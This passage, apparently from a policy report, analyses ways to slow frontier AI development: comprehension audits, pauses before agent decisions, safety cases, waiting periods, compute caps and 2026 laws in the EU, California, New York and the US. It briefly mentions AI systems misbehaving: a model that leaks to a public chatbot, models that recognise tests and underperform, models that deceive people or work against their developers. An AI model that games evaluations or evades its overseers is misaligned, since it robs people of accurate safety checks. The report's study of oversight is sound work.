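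Ronacher didn't think AI review removes the need for such limits. If machines can't be accountable, a person still has to understand a change to take responsibility for it, even if the best available model has already checked it. Otherwise agents will write and review code overnight "for humans to rubber stamp in the morning". A 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, supports part of this argument. It found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. But even people who feel accountable can't check carefully if they don't have the time, which is why Ronacher also wanted to limit the amount of work.

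He was less sure where this would lead. When factories replaced hand weavers, responsibility for bad cloth passed from the weaver to the factory, and he wondered whether the same was happening in software. He disliked the idea but said he didn't know what would make it work. The comparison shows a weakness in his argument, because companies already answer for products that no single employee fully understands.

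The case for AI review is strong where faults show up quickly and are easy to reverse. A factory can replace bad cloth, and a software company can often undo a bad release within minutes. A training run spoiled by missing data is much harder to undo, and holding the company responsible afterwards doesn't restore the lost weeks. The case for limiting output to what people can understand is stronger for work like this.

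The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Monperrus also wants people to approve high-risk changes. His arrangement works only if a company can recognise those changes before anyone has read them carefully. The company could test this by giving experienced engineers a random sample of the changes it had marked as low-risk, with enough time to understand each one, and counting the serious faults they find.

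## How developers could use review requirements to slow progress

A developer worried about its own speed could make a training run, a release or a new use of a model wait until someone has shown that it is ready. This is a form of pacing, which means deliberately setting when and how fast development proceeds. Companies usually try to keep slow reviewers from delaying work, but researchers and companies proposed several rules of this kind in 2026.

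| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | What stops | What lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audit | Auditors find that a team doesn't understand its own work | Auditors, with appeal to a review board | That work, and releases that depend on it | Auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap |
| Deliberate pacing | An agent is about to act on an important decision | The development team | The agent, or later steps that build on the decision | A person evaluates the decision |
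| Safety case | The company plans a large training run | The company | The run | The company accepts a written argument that the run is safe |
| Capability checkpoint | A model reaches a set level of ability | The company, or the government if the rule becomes law | Further increases in capability | The company meets the safety standard for that level |
| Waiting period | The company finishes training a frontier model | The company or the law | Use of the model to develop its successors | The period ends |
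| Compute cap | Research uses up its computing allowance | Whoever sets the cap | Further capabilities experiments | A new allowance or a higher cap |

### Auditing what researchers understand

Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits in response to the decline in human review. Auditors examine a "contribution", which is a piece of research that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. One contribution can include hundreds of commits and many pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, no matter how much AI did.

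The auditors follow the company's plans, code and use of compute. They choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as little human review. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. It lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles an oral examination. The researchers may use AI tools to find and show their work, but not to answer questions. As a group, the researchers must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the research process, and be familiar with the results. They don't have to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can.

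A team that fails must stop developing the contribution. The company can't release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A team with a gap in a less important area gets a conditional pass with a deadline. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release and must withdraw affected releases. The restrictions stay in place during an appeal and also apply if the team doesn't hold the meeting in time. If the expert on an important system leaves, colleagues who build on that system have about two months to relearn it.

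Such an audit could catch faults that code review misses. For example, the hypothetical program gives unfinished training runs a median score, although the team's leader believes it ignores them. Auditors could fail the contribution for that mistake alone.

Suppose 100 researchers complete 400 contributions a month, and each contribution has a 5 percent chance of being audited. Auditors would then do an average of 20 audits a month. If each audit takes 20 hours, the work would take 400 hours a month, or about 2.5 full-time staff.

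If the researchers don't properly understand 20 of the 400 contributions, there is a 36 percent chance that the auditors pick none of those 20 in a given month. With 45 such contributions, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Over three months, the auditors would miss the smaller problem only about 5 percent of the time. These figures assume that the auditors recognise poor understanding whenever they see it.

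The audits take little of the researchers' time. If three people attend each 90-minute meeting, 20 meetings use 90 of the roughly 16,000 hours that the researchers work in a month. A failed audit can delay work far more. If a team fails an audit of the program that prepares all the training data, work on the next model may have to wait until someone understands that program. A failed audit of a tool that few people use may not delay any other work.

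Researchers who expect an audit also work more carefully. If they spent four more hours on each contribution to make sure they could explain it, the extra work would take 1,600 hours a month, four times as long as the audits. If they could properly understand only 300 contributions a month, strict enforcement would push output towards 300, however many agents the company ran. The slowdown therefore comes from failed audits and more careful work, and it grows with the gap between how much agents produce and how much people can understand.

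No frontier developer has tried this. Bodkin and colleagues want outside auditors to apply rules already in a company's safety framework, but the pilot they suggest would not let the auditors stop any work. Even in the full version, the company's own research managers would enforce the limits. Few organisations have the expertise to do these audits, and most of them depend on developers to give them access. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition could lead companies to weaken the audits, and think the best protection would be rules imposed from outside on all competing developers.

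### Stopping an agent before an important decision

Auditors examine work after researchers have accepted it. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) proposed stopping earlier, while a person can still easily change the result. They define speed as output per unit of time and pace as how that speed is distributed over time. A team that deliberately paces its agents lets them run freely on routine work but makes them wait at important decisions.

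An agent may decide to use an outside software library, then write many components and tests that rely on it. A developer who reviews the finished work and dislikes the library must either accept it or redo most of the work. A pause for review before the agent builds on its choice would avoid this problem. But if the pause comes too early, the developer may not know enough to choose well.

Whether a pause saves time depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose waiting for a person delays the project by 4 hours, and redoing the work after a bad choice takes 30 hours. If the person would recognise a bad choice either during the pause or after the work was done, pausing saves time on average when the agent chooses badly more than 13 percent of the time. Deliberate pacing could therefore make a project finish sooner. Reichel and colleagues don't treat slower development as a goal in itself.

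Reichel and colleagues have limited evidence so far. They reviewed 20 sources, 8 of them academic, on why people slow down in software development. Most of these sources assume that developers write the code themselves and can think about the design as they write. Agents, however, can finish a feature before anyone has thought about whether it is worth adding. They plan to compare pauses before decisions with continuous monitoring and with review afterwards, but have not yet done so.

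### Safety cases and capability checkpoints

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal applies to a much larger unit of work, the training run. Before starting a large run, the company has to argue in a safety case that the run is acceptably safe. If the argument isn't convincing, the company delays the run while staff gather evidence or improve the safeguards.

Staff can also use a safety case to decide when to stop a run, because it states the assumptions that make the run safe. When an OpenAI model reached a public chatbot in September, it broke an assumption in its safety case, which gave the company a definite reason to end the run. The incident also shows the weakness of the method, since OpenAI had accepted an argument with a false assumption. Bodkin and colleagues noted that nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case showing that technical controls are enough for powerful models that might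 work against their developers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants outsiders to be able to check such claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. As he described the role, the company would still decide whether to stop work.

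The essay also proposes capability checkpoints, where a company whose model has reached a certain level of ability must show that its safety work has kept up before it goes further. By the end of November, checkpoints had become one of five principles that Amodei wanted in law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* describes them as mandatory safety thresholds for advancing models further.

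A checkpoint works only if the measurement behind it is accurate. If a model scores below the threshold because it recognises the test, the company continues when it should have stopped. The threshold is also hard to choose. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One of them thought that red lines became less relevant to the danger as they became more concrete. A comprehension audit partly avoids this problem because auditors judge the researchers rather than predict what the model could do.

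### Making a new model wait

A waiting period applies regardless of a model's test scores. Bodkin and colleagues summarise a proposal by Lifland and colleagues (2026) for a compulsory delay before a company can use a new model for AI research, along with a cap on the compute it uses for capabilities research. In late November, Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to improve future models. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026).

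Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Anthropic's own rule exempts safety work. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

Requiring a new model to pass review before developers can use it internally delays the next model by less than the length of the wait, as with other holds on internal use. The delay depends on how much the new model would have helped develop the next one.

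| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows a company little while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, but a lot once models greatly speed up the work on their successors. That suits a rule meant to prevent runaway self-improvement. If each model had to help build the next, a 60-day wait would also limit the company to about six generations a year, even if training took no time. A 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would limit the company very little.

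Companies could find ways around the rule. A developer might dispute whether a model "advances the frontier", or use an unfinished version before the 14 days begin. The exemption for safety work is also a problem because a better method for finding a model's mistakes can also make the model more capable. Evaluators inside the company could check how researchers used a model during the wait, but someone would still have to decide what counts as safety work.

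### Slow review as a natural brake

All these rules require a company to set up something new. Human reviewers already work more slowly than agents, so a developer might instead leave the review queue as it is and rely on it to slow progress. But the queue slows development only while it is the bottleneck and the company doesn't bypass it.

The longer useful changes wait for review, the more reason managers have to exempt similar changes, rely on an AI reviewer or accept a quick approval. The software company that told its developers to double their output let a growing share of changes skip human review. That company wasn't using review to slow progress, but an AI developer under competitive pressure would face the same temptation. It could relax its review rules without telling the public, whereas a company that had published an audit rule would at least have to break a promise.

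A review queue delays useful work as well as dangerous work. A long but harmless change may wait for days while a reviewer approves a risky one-line change in minutes. Safety teams also have to get their code through review, including monitoring systems, security fixes and tests for dangerous capabilities. If every review takes ten days, these safeguards are delayed by ten days too.

A company could solve part of this problem by reviewing safety work first. Suppose 9.9 changes a day reach a reviewer who can handle 10 a day, so the average change takes 10 days to get through review. If a fifth of the changes are safety work and the reviewer always takes them first, safety changes take about 0.2 days each and the others about 12.4 days. But teams in a hurry would have a reason to describe their changes as safety work, and the reviewer would still get through the same total amount of work.

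Limits on compute are harder to relax unnoticed than review requirements. An evaluator can check the company's records to see how many processors a project used, but an approval doesn't show whether the person who gave it understood the work. Secret projects are also less of a problem, because frontier research needs so much compute that the company has to keep track of it. A cap on total research compute would stop a company from moving processors to other models, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra.

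How much a cap slows research depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing experiments. Under Cotra's square-root formula, if AI makes labour 12 times as productive and the cap holds experiment compute constant, research effort still rises to about 3.5 times its current level. To keep research effort constant while labour doubles, a company would have to halve its experiment compute. But if extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, a fixed cap would hold research at its present pace.

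Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, or how tight a cap would have to be. Limiting only the growth of training compute would probably not have prevented Anthropic's recent acceleration, since METR found that this compute was growing no faster than before. A cap also doesn't help anyone understand the experiments it still allows. Comprehension audits do, but they don't directly limit the speed of a team that understands its work well, so a developer that wanted to control both speed and understanding would need both rules.

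### The dispute over slowing down

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to pledge that it would stop developing more capable models, even on its own, if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company removed the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

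The reason for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may achieve little beyond changing who is in front. Anthropic warned in its June essay that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. It still supported having the option to slow or pause, and said it expected to do so if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. A credible pause would also need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges whether those conditions are met.

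This support committed Anthropic to little at the time, because the systems needed to verify a pause didn't exist. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing. Days before publishing the essay, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A company about to sell shares can gain from describing its product as powerful enough to be dangerous. But it also takes a commercial risk if it tells investors it might stop, so the timing alone doesn't show what Anthropic intended.

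At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune, they included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the text. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made it easier for people with different views to sign.

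Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI. He compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that companies had to coordinate to slow down, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Pachocki has argued that the speed of development should follow confidence in its safety. Under this approach, a company would have no fixed timetable. It could speed up when its evidence of safety improved but would have to slow down when that evidence got worse. The weakness of this approach is that the people who judge the evidence usually also want the next model.

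The prisoner's dilemma in Axios' title is a situation in which two sides would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the other. Amodei has called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead.

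In September, he argued that slowing down had become worthwhile. He had thought the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can act on their own, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believed that even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, if companies used the time well.

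Several rivals agreed, at least in public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, according to the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk endorsed it too, but he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Withholding capabilities would protect the public from some misuse, but it would do little about AI systems that speed up research inside the company.

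Other executives objected. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can judge its own models, which works only if the models' safety doesn't depend on how fast competitors are moving. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has also objected to slowing down. His company sells processors to AI developers and would lose business if they trained less.

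Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, attacked the plan for a legal speed limit. Freedom Bunker quotes his argument that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but not at all about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also thought that rules only the largest developers could afford to follow would help those developers shut out newcomers. This second objection is stronger against audits, which need expert staff, than against a rule such as the 14-day wait, which applies only to models that advance the frontier and doesn't require a large legal team.

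People who want more than pacing were also dissatisfied. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, said slowing down wasn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei hadn't explained why he believed companies could do so safely. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company, since the answer would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to one that others don't join.

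### What became of the September commitments

In September, Anthropic promised to bring in outside evaluators with employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had partly kept its promise. Six METR researchers had been working with such access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

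Mowshowitz thought the developers were doing something useful but withholding some of the access they had promised evaluators, to protect trade secrets. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic shows that evaluators may also learn a great deal they can't share.

The promise to slow down was vaguer, and for two months it had little visible effect on releases. The Bulgarian news site Actualno pointed out in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that both companies kept releasing frontier models after September. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies said they had meant to moderate the pace of their work, not stop it. They may have trained the new models earlier, so the releases don't prove that they broke their promise. But they hadn't stated a pace, so nobody outside the companies could tell whether they were keeping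 the promise.

Anthropic's announcements at the end of November were more specific. Besides the 14-day wait, the company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, delayed full internal use of one frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones. The Business Times reported Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had led to the training delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Freedom Bunker reported that releases would resume once Anthropic got better at detecting misuse.

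These measures could slow Anthropic's research by very different amounts. The pause in general releases mostly affects customers. If the newest model makes research 20 percent faster than the previous one does, the 14-day wait sets research back by about two days. The postponed training could delay the next model by the full six weeks.

Anthropic wants to use the extra time to improve the next model's alignment and the company's own security. Punto Informatico reported that the company had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Engineers can fix many such problems and count how many remain, but it is harder to say when a model's alignment is good enough. Anthropic sets both goals itself and will judge in January whether it has met them. Its competitors have not made a similar commitment to wait. Google alone released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November,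 according to Freedom Bunker.

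## What governments can require, verify or speed up

Anthropic can postpone its own training but can't make Google or OpenAI wait. A government can make every developer in its jurisdiction wait. So far, governments have mostly asked developers to publish safety plans, report accidents and let outsiders examine their models, and development continues while officials read the results.

### Which rules make a developer wait

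None of the main rules in the European Union and the United States requires official approval before a developer trains a model, uses it internally or releases it. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it asks of a frontier developer | What can hold up work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | A Commission demand to restrict or withdraw a model |
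| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | The developer's own report, due by release |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | Nothing compulsory, since they regulate auditors | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety protocols, incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing beyond the developer's own paperwork |
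| Federal executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force, voluntary for developers | Government access for 30 days before release | Release, if the developer agrees |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Only the company's own controls |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

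The Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, but developers that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise covers training as well as release, though each company judges its own risks. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act also requires people who oversee "high-risk" systems to be able to understand what those systems can and can't do, but doesn't specify how well they must understand this. The rule is about uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it doesn't cover a developer's researchers.

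California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Developers must also send the state, normally every three months, summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If a company replaces its internal model every few weeks, the state may receive a summary about a model the company no longer uses.

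The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban but kept the duties to publish and report.

California's two newer laws concern auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", while AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom later brought the work of setting up both schemes forward to 2027. But under the final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company needs an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system.

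A company might still volunteer for an audit to protect itself in court. Under an early draft of the law in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing could show otherwise. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. The final law therefore gives developers less reason to volunteer than the draft would have.

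President Trump's June order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to a new model before its public release, Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. An earlier draft called for 90 days. Trump put off signing that version after objections from the industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In September, advocacy groups complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework for these reviews was still secret. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what the government examines during the 30 days or what happens if it finds a problem.

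Officials can act much faster under older powers. In June, the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models (Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The department needed neither a new AI law nor a finding that the models had failed a test. Such an order mainly affects customers, but it would also slow research if it covered a developer's own foreign staff.

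In the White House accord, six companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee it all. The accord names no government auditor and no common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other".

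On 3 December, the companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines, which are to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could report that a company's monitoring had failed, but the accord doesn't require the company to then stop training. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

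Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political content. The rules exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so they don't stop a Chinese developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

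This gap exists almost everywhere. Bodkin and colleagues pointed out that rules triggered by public release do not address risks from automated research, and that the models in the most serious recent incidents had not been released.

### What a compulsory wait would need

California may close part of the gap. On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would let the state cap the use of AI to build its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are not law. Wiblin reported in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature was due to return on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to follow through.

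A licence would be the strictest way to make developers wait. A company would need official approval before starting a large training run or using a finished model internally, and the regulator would need staff able to judge the applications. Suppose six companies each submit four models a year, and each review occupies eight specialists for six weeks. That is 1,152 weeks of work a year, enough to occupy about 25 full-time specialists. If each company also had to submit 36 other large runs a year, the regulator would need about 250.

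Paying 250 specialists would cost a small fraction of what frontier developers spend on processors. Recruiting them would be harder, because the developers want the same people. A regulator staffed only for the average load would also have a queue whenever several applications arrived together. Human review for the licence could then become the binding constraint on AI development, whereas Anthropic's own code review does not appear to be one.

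A fixed waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei wants in law, takes less expertise to enforce than a licence. Inspectors need to know when training ended and whether anyone used the model for research before the period ended, and the company's computer logs should show both. Deciding whether to extend the wait takes as much knowledge as deciding on a licence. The law also has to specify what happens if the agency reaches no decision in time. The work remains on hold under a licence but goes ahead under a waiting period.

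California's panel also recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A reporting requirement would do little to slow developers, but officials need to know how much of this computing there is to set a sensible cap. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that AI research will be automated almost entirely out of public view, and that the public may not notice even a large acceleration.

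A legal cap on the processors an AI agent may use has to define which processors count. Suppose an agent runs on 100 processors and launches an experiment on 10,000 more. If the law counts only the processors running the agent, a cap of 1,000 allows the experiment. If it also counts those running the experiment, the same cap forbids it, even though a person could have launched an identical experiment by hand. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson discusses the related problem of telling ordinary AI development from true recursive self-improvement. Agents already do much of the ordinary work, so a rule that covered every use of them would cover almost everything a frontier developer does.

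Regulators need access to companies' evidence as well as the expertise to judge it. METR's evaluators saw a great deal at Anthropic that they could not publish. California's panel proposes that licensed evaluators give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could then act on evidence that a company wants to keep from its competitors. But they would also hold some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and leaking them would help other companies develop AI faster, undermining the agency's effort to slow development.

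Finally, officials need authority to stop the work. Under the California proposal, the state could order a developer to shut down a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards. This is appropriate in an emergency, when waiting for a judge could be dangerous. The panel's separate power to cap automated research matters more for the pace of development, because no single day's progress in a gradual acceleration would count as an imminent catastrophe.

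### Why one government's gate may move the work

If only one jurisdiction requires approval, a developer may avoid it by going elsewhere. How easily it can do so depends on which step needs approval. If a model needs approval before release, the company can release it later in that market and continue its research as before. Avoiding approval for training is harder because the company has to train in a data centre outside the jurisdiction, and even that won't work if the law applies wherever the company trains. A rule about how researchers use a new model is harder still to avoid, since the researchers would have to move.

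Wiblin argued that if fully automated AI research is less than a year away, frontier developers could not leave California in time, because they can't relocate all their researchers in a few months. California's laws can also apply, within limits, to companies that do business in the state. Wiblin considered a court challenge a more likely obstacle than relocation. The White House has proposed that federal law override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but this would require an act of Congress, and Wiblin thought there weren't enough votes.

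The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to California's auditing laws for a different reason, saying they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. That would burden companies if they had to prove the same thing to several different officials. OpenAI nevertheless supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, which would also bind its competitors.

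The main international worry is losing a lead. Freedom Bunker reported Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new model doubled the speed of research on the next, a 90-day wait would delay each successor by 45 days. With two generations a year, an American developer would lose 90 days annually. A Chinese competitor that had been moving at the same speed and faced no such rule would close a six-month gap in two years and a twelve-month gap in about four.

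A country could decide that the extra safety is worth losing some of its lead, particularly if it uses the time well. The calculation also assumes that the competitor's progress doesn't depend on the leader's. If the competitor learns partly by copying released American models, it will slow down too when the leader does. But the leader loses more ground with every year that only it has to wait, which is why most proposals for a long slowdown depend on countries agreeing to it and being able to check each other's compliance.

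### Why hidden training is hard to detect

Anthropic's June essay compared a verified slowdown with the treaties that limited nuclear missiles. Those treaties took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". A silo has one purpose and a recognisable shape, whereas a data centre used to train a frontier model may look from outside like one used to answer customers' questions. The same processors can do both on different days.

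The amount of hardware to look for also keeps shrinking. Assume that a training run takes 10^26 operations and that each processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful ones a second:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 processor-seconds, or about 2.9 million processor-days

With 30,000 processors, the run takes about 96 days. Algorithms also improve, and Hyperdimensional cites an estimate by Amodei that developers get roughly four times as much out of the same compute each year. At that rate, training an equally capable model in 96 days would take 7,500 processors a year later and about 1,900 the year after. A site of that size would draw only a few megawatts, like many ordinary data centres. Any legal threshold set as a number of computing operations would become too high within a year or two.

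Secretly overtaking every other developer is harder than secretly copying last year's best model. A developer that tries it has to match the companies at the current frontier, which use far more computing, and needs the power, cooling and large supply of advanced chips to do so. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of noticing the attempt. Research on better algorithms is the hardest to detect, because much of it takes only small experiments and leaves few traces outside the company.

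Advanced chips are the most promising thing to track because only a few companies design and make them. Goldstein argued that nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring this supply chain and installing physical means of verification. He also reported that the total computing capacity of AI chips had grown by more than 300 percent a year since 2022, so most of the chips inspectors would need to trace are recent. Sales records can show who bought the chips, but not what the buyers run on them.

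Inspectors need technology that confirms what a processor did without revealing the company's code. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, lead a consortium with industry to develop it. The consortium would set up test hardware for companies, officials and nonprofits, and arrange for one fully verifiable data centre to be built. This would give negotiators a working example to copy, but it would provide little information about sites that a country had not declared.

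### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". One government could use the incident channel to warn the other that an AI agent has escaped and is attacking computers abroad. A shared limit on development would also need agreed thresholds and inspections.

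Goldstein doubted that China would accept such a limit, because it wants to erase the American advantage in computing. He thought China had shown interest in safeguards mainly to weaken that advantage. Some leading Chinese and Western researchers have found common ground through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bodkin and colleagues quote the group's 2024 statement, under which an AI system could copy or improve itself only if people explicitly approved and took part. The principle would suit a treaty, but a person can approve an improvement without understanding it.

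Trump has refused to slow American companies. In May, when he put off signing the draft with the 90-day review, he said he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" over China (Binary Breakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). In late September he promised never to "stifle" AI and said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June order and a security memorandum issued four days later as a more careful approach than the administration's earlier one. Trump's refusal to slow companies and Klare's reading may be compatible, because the order gives officials an early look at new models but no way to delay them.

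Several other heads of state asked for more in September, when they issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models." The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, responded by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*). Governments outside the United States and China can restrict what companies sell in their markets, but few have a frontier developer whose training they could stop.

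### How governments could speed up outside review

A government that requires more checking can also pay for it, most simply by hiring evaluators, as the United States and Britain have done at their AI testing institutes. Extra evaluators shorten delays only where work is waiting for outside tests, not where code changes are waiting for review inside a company.

Governments can also license private regulators and leave most of the hiring to them. Gillian Hadfield, who sat on Newsom's panel and co-wrote the comprehension audit proposal, and Anthropic's Jack Clark have argued for this approach. The government would set the required results, and developers would have to use a licensed private regulator to show that they had met them. Private regulators could pay more than a government agency and adapt their tests faster. But they would also compete for customers, and developers would have reason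 to prefer the quickest and most lenient.

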